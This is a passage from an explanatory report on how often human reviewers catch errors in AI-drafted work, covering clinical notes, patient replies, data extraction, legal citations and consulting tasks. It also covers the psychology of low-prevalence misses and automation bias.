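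Measurements of unchecked AI extractions cannot fill that gap. Gartlehner's slides describe an earlier test in which Claude, working alone, got 6 of 160 data elements (3.8%) wrong. It missed four, made one rounding error and invented figures for one treatment group. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2% of the data the model extracted was wrong. Both rates are lower than the 9.0% error rate that remained after people had verified Claude's work in the six systematic reviews. Checking presumably didn't add errors, but the tests used different papers and different lists of data, so subtracting one rate from another doesn't show what share of errors the checkers caught.

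Older research on data extraction by people gives a rough idea of what verification achieves. In Gartlehner's summary, the error rate is 34% to 36% when one person extracts the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verifies the result, and 14% to 16% when two people extract everything independently. If these rates are comparable, verification removes about 30% to 55% of the errors, which is similar to what code reviewers achieve. A full second extraction does only slightly better, so for human drafts, a single check seems to provide most of the benefit of doing the work twice.

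Newer evidence on AI-assisted extraction is limited. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial from 2026, had people extract data on emerging infectious diseases both with and without AI. They averaged 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Every entry was correct in both conditions, but 9 entries with AI and 11 without are far too few to detect an error rate of a few percent.

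*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a closer repeat of the comparison in the six reviews, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 trials involving children. One pair of people will extract and verify the data by hand. In the other pair, one person will prompt the model and the other will verify its output. The protocol also includes a test of whether the model can correct its own errors.

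### Notes of a recorded visit

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. The source is that conversation, which the clinician may have heard hours earlier, rather than a written document they have open.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians graded 356 of the drafts and reported that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% misused something from the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. In 5.3%, the problem could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft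 contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan.

The physicians graded notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, so the count leaves out anything they had forgotten. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a more controlled test, in which medical residents and researchers acted out scripts based on 11 real visits while one of two commercial scribes recorded them. The residents found errors in 31 of the 44 drafts, or 70%, with an average of 2.9 errors per draft. Much of the difference from the pilot could come from stricter counting of minor faults or from the choice of products and visits.

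Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit. In the pilot at Davis, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left about 15% of notes unedited. They may have read those notes closely and found nothing to change, since two thirds of the graded drafts had no reported problem. A physician could also rewrite a third of a note for style and still miss a wrong dose.

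Most edits concern medical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could fall under several headings. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, while changes of wording or tone were much less common. One clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often drafts need correcting. It also can't show what the clinicians missed.

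### The time that scribes save

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also found that researchers rarely measure editing time. Most studies use logs from the electronic record system, which show the total time clinicians spend on documentation.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) summarises the main results. In the largest study, of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Clinicians mostly chose whether to adopt one, so the scribe may not account for the whole difference. In a trial with 66 practitioners, time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a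 day. Another trial randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to their usual practice. One product reduced time in notes by 9.5%, and the other had no clear effect.

These savings are small enough to depend on how carefully clinicians read. Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients in eight hours and spends 4.5 minutes editing each draft, or 90 minutes in total. A saving of 16 minutes is 48 seconds per note, so reading each draft for 48 seconds longer would eliminate it. Skimming the drafts would make the saving look much larger.

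The studies of scribes in everyday use do not show which of these is happening. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, October 2026) notes that they concentrate on documentation time and clinicians' workload, and do not measure whether clinicians catch the errors in the drafts. This measurement is particularly important for trainees. In the study of five institutions, resident physicians saved 94 minutes per eight hours, about seven times the average for all adopters. Residents may have more paperwork to save on, but they are also still learning to recognise mistakes in notes.

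### What review removed from dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues do cite one figure for the benefit of human review, a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. It comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied notes that physicians dictated in 2016, years before AI scribes. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care or cause trouble with billing or a lawsuit.

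The physicians dictated each note in full, and software converted the speech to text. A professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues carefully transcribed 217 recordings themselves and compared each transcript with the note at every stage.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
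|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half, from 41 to 21. A clinician who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the physicians' review is the closer comparison, although they had only the harder errors left to find. Their task was also simpler than editing an AI scribe's note, because the text was supposed to repeat their own words. An AI scribe has to select and summarise what matters from a conversation, which creates more opportunities for error.

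Zhou and colleagues report a median "physician review time" of more than 23 hours, measured from when the note came back to when the physician signed it. Almost all of that time is waiting, and they do not report how much work these reviews took.

Even annotators whose only task was to compare the notes with the recordings missed errors. When two of these annotators independently marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other marked. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to everyday words, but about a fifth involved clinical information.

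### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions made up 88 of the 127 errors in Biro's test. They were also the most common fault in the Davis pilot, and missed data was the most common error in the systematic reviews, with or without AI.

Biro argues that clinicians may find omissions the hardest errors to spot. A wrong statement is on the page, so the reader only has to recognise that it is wrong. To find an omission, the reader has to remember the missing detail unprompted, which gets harder if they have since seen several more patients. This is plausible, but Biro's test did not measure how often clinicians catch each kind of error.

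The dictated notes provide a limited test. One physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that didn't look wrong, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored the words. The signed note therefore read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain.

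Overall, missing words rose from 35% of errors in the drafts to 41% in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers were somewhat worse at finding them than at finding other errors. But the physicians removed about 24% of the missing-word errors that reached them and only 18% of the added-word errors. Missing words often make a sentence read oddly, whereas an AI draft that skips a whole topic can still read smoothly. The dictation results may therefore understate how often reviewers overlook omissions in drafts by AI scribes.

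People working without AI also leave information out, so an omission by AI is not always a reason to prefer unaided work. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff failed to record half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. They report that in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail. An invented sentence may also do more harm than an omission. In the research they reviewed, 44% of invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions.

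### Translation

Translators call correcting a machine translation post-editing. According to *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026), researchers proposed it because translating from scratch is slow and demanding, and several studies now rate AI translations of single sentences close to or better than human ones. High ratings mean that the draft sentences have few defects, but they don't measure how much time post-editing saves or how many errors translators leave in. They also don't cover faults that appear only across a document, such as a technical term translated in two different ways.

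A missing sentence is easier to notice in a translation than in a clinical note because each sentence usually has a counterpart in the original, but the reviewer still has to read both texts closely. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports that researchers found it slow and mentally demanding to mark and classify the errors in about twenty texts, all based on abstracts of scientific papers. Classifying errors takes more effort than correcting them, so this is only weak evidence of how much effort post-editing takes. Without times and error counts for the same texts both post-edited and translated from scratch, the study can't show whether post-editing is less work.

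### When a source makes checking cheap

A reviewer verifies a statement in a draft by finding the matching passage in the source and comparing the two. In the systematic reviews, the whole AI-assisted process took roughly half a minute per entry. Each entry was a short, specific fact of the kind that papers tend to report in predictable places, such as a table of patients' characteristics. A summary sentence that draws on several pages would take much longer to verify.

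Finding missing content can require reading the entire source. A standard table helps because it has a cell for every item the researchers want, which makes an empty cell obvious. But Gartlehner's example instructions tell the model to write "not reported" when it cannot find an item. That entry is slow to verify because there is no passage to compare it with, so the reviewer has to search the paper until they are satisfied that the item isn't there. This may be why missed data remained the most common error even though people had verified every table.

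A clinical note usually has no such list of required items, and its source may not be kept. O'Kane and colleagues report that products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. If the recording is kept, replaying a 15-minute visit takes more than three times as long as the average edit. Checking the note from memory is much quicker, but memory is least reliable for details the clinician has forgotten. Tools that link each statement in a note to the matching part of the transcript make wrong statements faster to find, but they provide no link for an allergy the note omits.

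## What does checking cost when a document rests on expert judgement?

A clinician can check an AI scribe's note against the conversation it describes, but for some documents no source contains the right answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply was that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. To find the fault in the draft, the physician had to think about what might be causing the nausea, which is much of the work of answering the message.

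Reviewers of business analysis or legal argument are in a similar position. If they have to redo part of the reasoning, checking should take a larger share of the production time than just comparing facts with a source would. They may also be tempted to approve a draft because it reads well, without checking its reasoning.

### Reviewing professional work

In OpenAI's GDPval study, the broadest comparison of doing professional work with reviewing it, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a result, or 27% as long. Even with a perfect, instant draft, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing it could work at most about 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109). Lijo's limit is slightly lower, at 3.6, because it includes the few minutes that GPT-5 takes.

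Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 makes an expert 1.12 times as fast if the expert tries it once and redoes failed drafts by hand, and 1.39 times as fast if the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough. The second approach takes about 2.6 drafts on average, because 39% of drafts succeed. Each draft takes about 113.5 minutes to produce and review, so the total is about 291 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task by hand.

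| Model | Drafts rated better than the professional's | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Producing and reviewing a draft takes about 28% as long as doing the task, so trying the AI saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are good enough. GPT-4o's success rate was far below that level, and o4-mini's was barely above it. A newer model that succeeded 80% of the time would make the work about 2.1 times as fast with one try and about 2.8 times as fast with repeated tries.

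These estimates multiply averages, which probably makes them too high. GPT-5's drafts succeeded less often on longer tasks, so the tasks an expert would have to redo take longer than average. The repeated-tries estimate also gives every task the same 39% chance of success, although the model may fail at some tasks every time. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

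The 109 minutes is the average time graders took the first time they graded a particular task. They read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled versions and justified their choice. This is not a direct measurement of professionals reviewing AI drafts in their own jobs. A professional checking one draft of their own assignment might finish sooner, because they would already know the background. They might also take longer, because graders could compare the AI's work with a human expert's, which makes omissions easier to notice, and did not have to find every error. The limit on the speed-up would be 6.7 if a real review took 60 minutes, and 2 if it took 200 minutes.

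The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always knows whether a draft is good enough. Expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's version, they preferred the AI's version in 23% of ratings. An expert would therefore redo some drafts unnecessarily and accept some they should have rejected.

GDPval's tasks came with unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out what context it needed. An expert would have to spend time supplying that context or accept more failed drafts.

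### Errors in replies to patients

A small experiment on medical advice measured how often reviewers approve a faulty draft. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

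- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians sent a reply that did not adequately correct each error. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. The average miss rate was 66.6%, so the physicians detected about a third of the errors, close to the rate at which the BMJ's peer reviewers reported planted errors in research papers.

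Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 failed to correct each error, so at least four of them must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A record that a clinician edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that they caught its errors.

The need for medical reasoning doesn't explain all of the missed errors. Physicians could have checked the drug name and the vaccination advice by looking them up, yet at least 13 missed each of those errors. Some may have noticed the misspelled drug name and thought it harmless, but that would not explain why they missed the outdated advice.

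In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians still called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort, and 75% considered them safe to use. Their approval is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error and the physicians could not take into account errors they hadn't noticed. But 22% of the drafts contained an error and the physicians missed two thirds of these, so about 15% of all the replies they sent still contained one.

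The 15% applies only to this mix of drafts, since the experimenters chose how many errors to include. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of simulated messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts risked severe harm or death. The physicians in the experiment were also not answering real patients. None wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show that using AI made the replies worse. A doctor who overlooks ketoacidosis in a draft might also overlook it without AI.

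Missed errors can also make AI appear to save more time under GDPval's formula. Suppose reviewers noticed only a third of the 61% of GPT-5 drafts that failed to beat the professional's version. They would redo about 20% of the tasks instead of 61%, and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to about 2.1. But about 41% of the finished work would be drafts that a perfect reviewer would have rejected. These numbers are only illustrative, because professionals who spend nearly two hours on a review may detect far more errors than physicians answering messages.

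### Whether editing a reply takes longer than writing it

Dartmouth's article reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than it would take to write the replies themselves. In the research behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) inferred the amount of editing from differences between texts and did not time anyone.

The researchers collected patients' messages and clinicians' replies from a hospital's online portal, and had other clinicians reply to some of the messages under less time pressure. They also had AI models draft replies to the same messages. They used another AI model to look for content in the draft that matched each sentence in a clinician's reply. They counted unmatched sentences in the reply as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched parts of the draft as text to delete. They combined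 the two into a score that they interpret as the share of editing a draft would save.

Among the leading commercial models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what a good reply contains, had the best overall score, 0.26. The researchers describe this as a 26% reduction in edits. Its drafts included about 43% of the content in the clinician's replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched those replies.

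When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, slightly lower than the AI's drafts. This weakens the support that the AI's score seems to give Dartmouth's claim, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a draft is bad. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, and many of the differences are not defects. A physician might well send a colleague's draft with few changes, even though they would have written something else.

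The score also counts additions and deletions equally, although writing a new paragraph takes much longer than deleting an unwanted one. Dartmouth quotes Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, as saying that someone editing 75% of a message "may be" spending more time than if they had started from scratch. He also says that physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth says that future work will measure how long doctors spend editing.

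In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) timed physicians using AI-drafted replies in a 2023 pilot at the University of California, San Diego. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive the drafts immediately or after a three-week delay, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not take part. The physicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and software logged their actions for 10,679 replies.

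Physicians spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply when drafts were available (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%). They then spent about 6% less time on the reply itself, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Before the pilot, the typical volunteer took about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to reply, so these changes amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying. The replies also became 18% longer. On average, the drafts seem to have shifted time from writing to reading without changing the total much.

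These logs measure checking time imperfectly. The reading period covers the patient's message as well as the draft, and it starts from the physician's most recent click on the message. If a physician read the message, opened the patient's record and came back, the log leaves out the earlier reading. The researchers also did not measure how many errors the physicians missed, so they could not tell whether a few extra seconds of reading was enough.

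Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a similar trade-off at a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of it, they wrote the reply faster but spent longer reading before they acted, and the total time was about the same. Clinicians probably kept more of the drafts for easy messages, which may partly explain the faster writing.

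Clinicians may value the drafts even when using them saves no time. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell. This may be because starting from a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

The timed studies do not support the claim that editing usually takes longer than writing. Editing could still take longer for some messages, especially if a physician repairs a long, unsuitable draft. A physician who recognises early that a draft is unsuitable and starts again loses only the time spent reading it.

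### Consultants on a task that AI gets wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared the accuracy of management consultants who had AI with that of consultants who did not, a comparison missing from both GDPval and the experiment with faulty drafts. For one part of the trial, the researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI model handled badly. The task had a correct answer, so they could score every consultant's recommendation. Two groups worked with AI and one without.

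| | Correct answers | Minutes | Minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | 44.6 |
| With AI, faster group | 60.0% | 26.2 | 43.7 |
| With AI, slower group | 70.6% | 30.9 | 43.8 |

The consultants with AI saved 7 to 12 minutes, but they were wrong 2 to 2.5 times as often. The last column shows each group's time divided by its accuracy, which is almost the same for every group. In a given number of hours, consultants with AI would have produced about as many correct answers as those without it, but 2.3 to 3.7 times as many wrong ones. A client who could not tell which answers were wrong would have gained nothing from the extra speed, and their losses would have depended on how much harm came from acting on the bad advice.

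Consultants could have avoided these errors by checking more, since most of those without AI solved the problem in under 40 minutes. But a thorough check would have meant working through the case independently, which would have used up most of the time AI saved them. The trial did not measure checking time separately from other work, so it gives no detection rate for the AI's mistakes.

The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, but Lijo points out that someone who knows the AI makes mistakes may still check very little if an error would have few consequences for them, as might be the case in an experiment. The published results fit both explanations.

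The researchers deliberately chose a task that the AI was weak at, so the results cannot show how often consultants make mistakes in normal work with AI. Lijo reports that consultants with AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. A newer model might also solve the problem that this one got wrong. The task was difficult to review because it looked ordinary, so nothing warned the consultants that it needed a closer check.

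### Legal work with AI

In a similar trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. They timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were consistently and substantially faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Fast and slow students saved about the same number of minutes, so the fastest saved the largest share of their time.

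*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of AI, a model that reasons through a problem before answering (OpenAI's o1-preview) and a legal tool that retrieves relevant sources and bases its answers on them (Vincent AI). According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), 127 law students took part, and both tools improved the quality of their work on four of six assignments. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six. If productivity here means work done per hour, the time for each of those five assignments fell by 33% to 57%.

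These gains are much larger than GDPval's estimates for GPT-5, even though o1-preview is an older model. The students could use any part of an AI answer and repair the rest, whereas GDPval assumes that an expert discards every unsatisfactory draft and starts again. Students probably also have more to gain, because they take longer to find the relevant law than professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

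The researchers also counted instances of invented material in the finished assignments. vLex, which sells Vincent AI, reports the totals in *Ready for Primetime* as 3 with Vincent AI, 4 without AI and 11 with o1-preview. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, calls for two assignments per student under each condition. If all 127 students completed them, each total covers 254 assignments, and the rate was about one instance per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 64 without AI.

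The count for unaided work shows that AI is not the only source of such errors, but it also makes the numbers harder to interpret. If o1-preview had no effect on the error rate, chance alone would split 15 errors at least as unevenly as 11 and 4 about 12% of the time. Retrieving real sources may well prevent inventions, but a difference between 3 and 4 is too small to show it. The totals include only escaped defects, the errors that remained after students had a chance to check their work. Nobody counted how many inventions the students removed from the AI's drafts, so the trial provides no detection rate.

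Revising finished work with AI can also make it worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* summarises later research by Schwarcz in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. They had to judge whether each change was an improvement, and a skilled writer has more good text to lose by accepting a bad change.

### Invented citations in court

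A lawyer with access to a legal database can check that a cited case exists by searching for it, without the judgement needed to check a legal argument. Even so, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. Some filers represent themselves and may not subscribe to a commercial database, which makes the check harder for them.

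*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) notes that the American Bar Association's guidance tells lawyers to verify everything an AI tool produces. The paper also quotes a judge who complained that fabricated citations had forced the court "to spend excessive time", at the expense of taxpayers and of other people waiting for their cases. A lawyer who doesn't check citations saves a few minutes, but the court and the opposing side then spend far longer dealing with the fabricated ones.

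The output of specialist legal tools still needs checking. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, and found they gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Some providers had claimed that such tools would eliminate invented citations. The tools may have improved since 2024.

AI could do some of the checking, but people would have to review its false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five AI models could find them. With search access, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but it took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and performed poorly on subtle errors. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are correct, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its reports were correct,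 so a lawyer would have to dismiss roughly three false alarms for every two real errors it found.

Checking a citation also means reading the judgment and working out whether it supports the lawyer's point, which takes longer than confirming that the case exists. If lawyers sometimes skip a search that takes a few minutes, they may also skip this slower work. An opponent or judge is less likely to notice, because a real case that doesn't support the point is much harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

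The filings alone are not enough to calculate a miss rate for lawyers' checking, because that requires the number of AI drafts that contained a false citation before checking, including those that lawyers corrected. A count of 1,000 bad filings would mean a miss rate of 50% if there were 2,000 such drafts, but 1% if there were 100,000. The count also leaves out false citations that no judge or opponent has noticed. It could rise because lawyers are checking less, more of them are using AI, or courts have started to look more carefully.

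## What makes reviewers catch more or fewer defects?

Some lawyers file briefs with invented citations that a single search would expose, so people miss easy defects as well as hard ones. A reviewer may never look at the faulty passage, may look at it without recognising the fault, or may recognise the fault and leave it in. The detection rate is the chance that none of these happens:

detection rate = chance of looking at the defect × chance of recognising it once seen × chance of acting on it once recognised

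If each of the three chances is 80%, the reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the defects, about what Basili and Selby measured for people checking code. Even if that reviewer looked at every line, the detection rate would rise only to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

### Where reviewers look

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 practitioners and students reviewed a change to several files. The researchers varied the order of the files, and reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early. The bug was the same wherever its file appeared, so reviewers probably paid less attention to later files.

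Reviewers may also miss defects because they have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems and decision aids, and found that people monitor automation less well when they are doing other tasks at the same time, a lapse known as complacency. If this also applies to code review, a developer who fits reviews in between other tasks will catch fewer bugs than one who only does reviews. But this extrapolates from the finding, because monitoring an automated system is a different job from reading a draft.

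A reader can also look straight at an error and not see it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, give the example of a repeated word in a carefully proofread email. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, cited by Tufano and colleagues, 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked, which suggests that they could recognise those bugs once they knew what to look for.

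### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

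The misses could rise because people get worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they become less willing to report one. Researchers separate these using two quantities from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the false alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the person reports one. A person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before reporting a target.

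Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of defects and wrongly queries 7% of sound items. Their sensitivity is 2.95 and their criterion is 0. If their criterion rises to 0.95 and their sensitivity stays the same, they miss 30% of defects and wrongly query 0.8% of sound items.

| | Criterion 0 | Criterion 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 7% | 30% |
| Sound items wrongly queried | 7% | 0.8% |
| Share of queries that are right, if 50% of items are defective | 93% | 99% |
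| Share of queries that are right, if 1% of items are defective | 12% | 48% |

The false alarm rates are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer who isn't lazy might still raise their criterion. When only 1% of items are defective, about seven out of eight queries from a reviewer with the lower criterion are false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

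If the effect carries over to reviewing AI drafts, reviewers would miss a larger share of a more accurate AI system's mistakes, but fewer mistakes would probably get past them overall. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed a target in 3.5% of all images when half the images contained one (0.50 × 0.07), but in only 0.3% when 1% did (0.01 × 0.30). Making targets 50 times rarer therefore reduced the number of misses by a factor of only about 12.

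The effect may be weaker in review, for several reasons. All of these experiments tested visual search, where a person decides in seconds whether an image contains a target. Most used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, whereas physicians at Davis found a problem in about a third of the AI scribe notes they graded. It isn't clear whether to compare the target rate with the defect rate per note or per sentence, since a note with one wrong sentence in 50 is defective, but only 2% of its sentences are wrong.

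Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when the experimenter told people after each image whether they were right. Reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. Without it, people sorting images into categories sometimes shift the opposite way, counting more things as targets when real ones become rare. A reviewer who seldom finds a bug might likewise start to report trivial faults.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the misses. Searchers may stop looking too early, or they may see a target but need more evidence before calling it one. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* supports the second explanation when the objects are moving. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.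 If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter sessions might help, though they would do less for a reviewer who is paying attention but has come to expect sound work.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. A software team could imitate the bursts by planting known bugs in some changes and telling reviewers which ones they missed, but it would have to remove every planted bug before release.

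### Trust in the AI's answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Reviewers may approve a faulty draft because defects are rare, but automation bias can lead them to do so even when defects are common. A reviewer may defer to a system that is often wrong because they trust its output over their own judgment.

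*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a physician sends a patient the AI's outdated vaccination advice. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) is the largest recent experiment on this, with 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Participants checked labels on tables of emissions data that they believed an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. Some may have noticed the error but decided it was not worth fixing. Others may have looked less closely because they knew that finding an error would mean more work. The researchers describe the tendency to under-report errors as weak.

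Checking also varied with people's attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI less changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes.

Varying the accuracy of the labels on the first three screens had no effect on how people checked the next seven, so a few accurate labels did not make people noticeably more careless. Three screens may be too few to build trust, though, and a developer who has approved hundreds of sound changes from the same AI tool might behave differently.

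Automation bias may also be weaker at work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. The studies that found it often paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake or expertise in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. But the practising physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the errors in drafted replies, though not necessarily because they trusted the drafts.

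Evidence from programming is less direct. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) linked 54% of the 808 actions developers took with an AI model to at least one cognitive bias. The researchers classified what developers did, not whether the code contained defects, so this figure is not a miss rate. Developers later reversed 29% of the actions, so they did not accept everything the model produced.

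*Trusting the Tool* notes that having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance. This works for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision but is less useful for a draft, because someone who writes their own version first has already spent the time needed to produce it.

### Checklists, tests and links to sources

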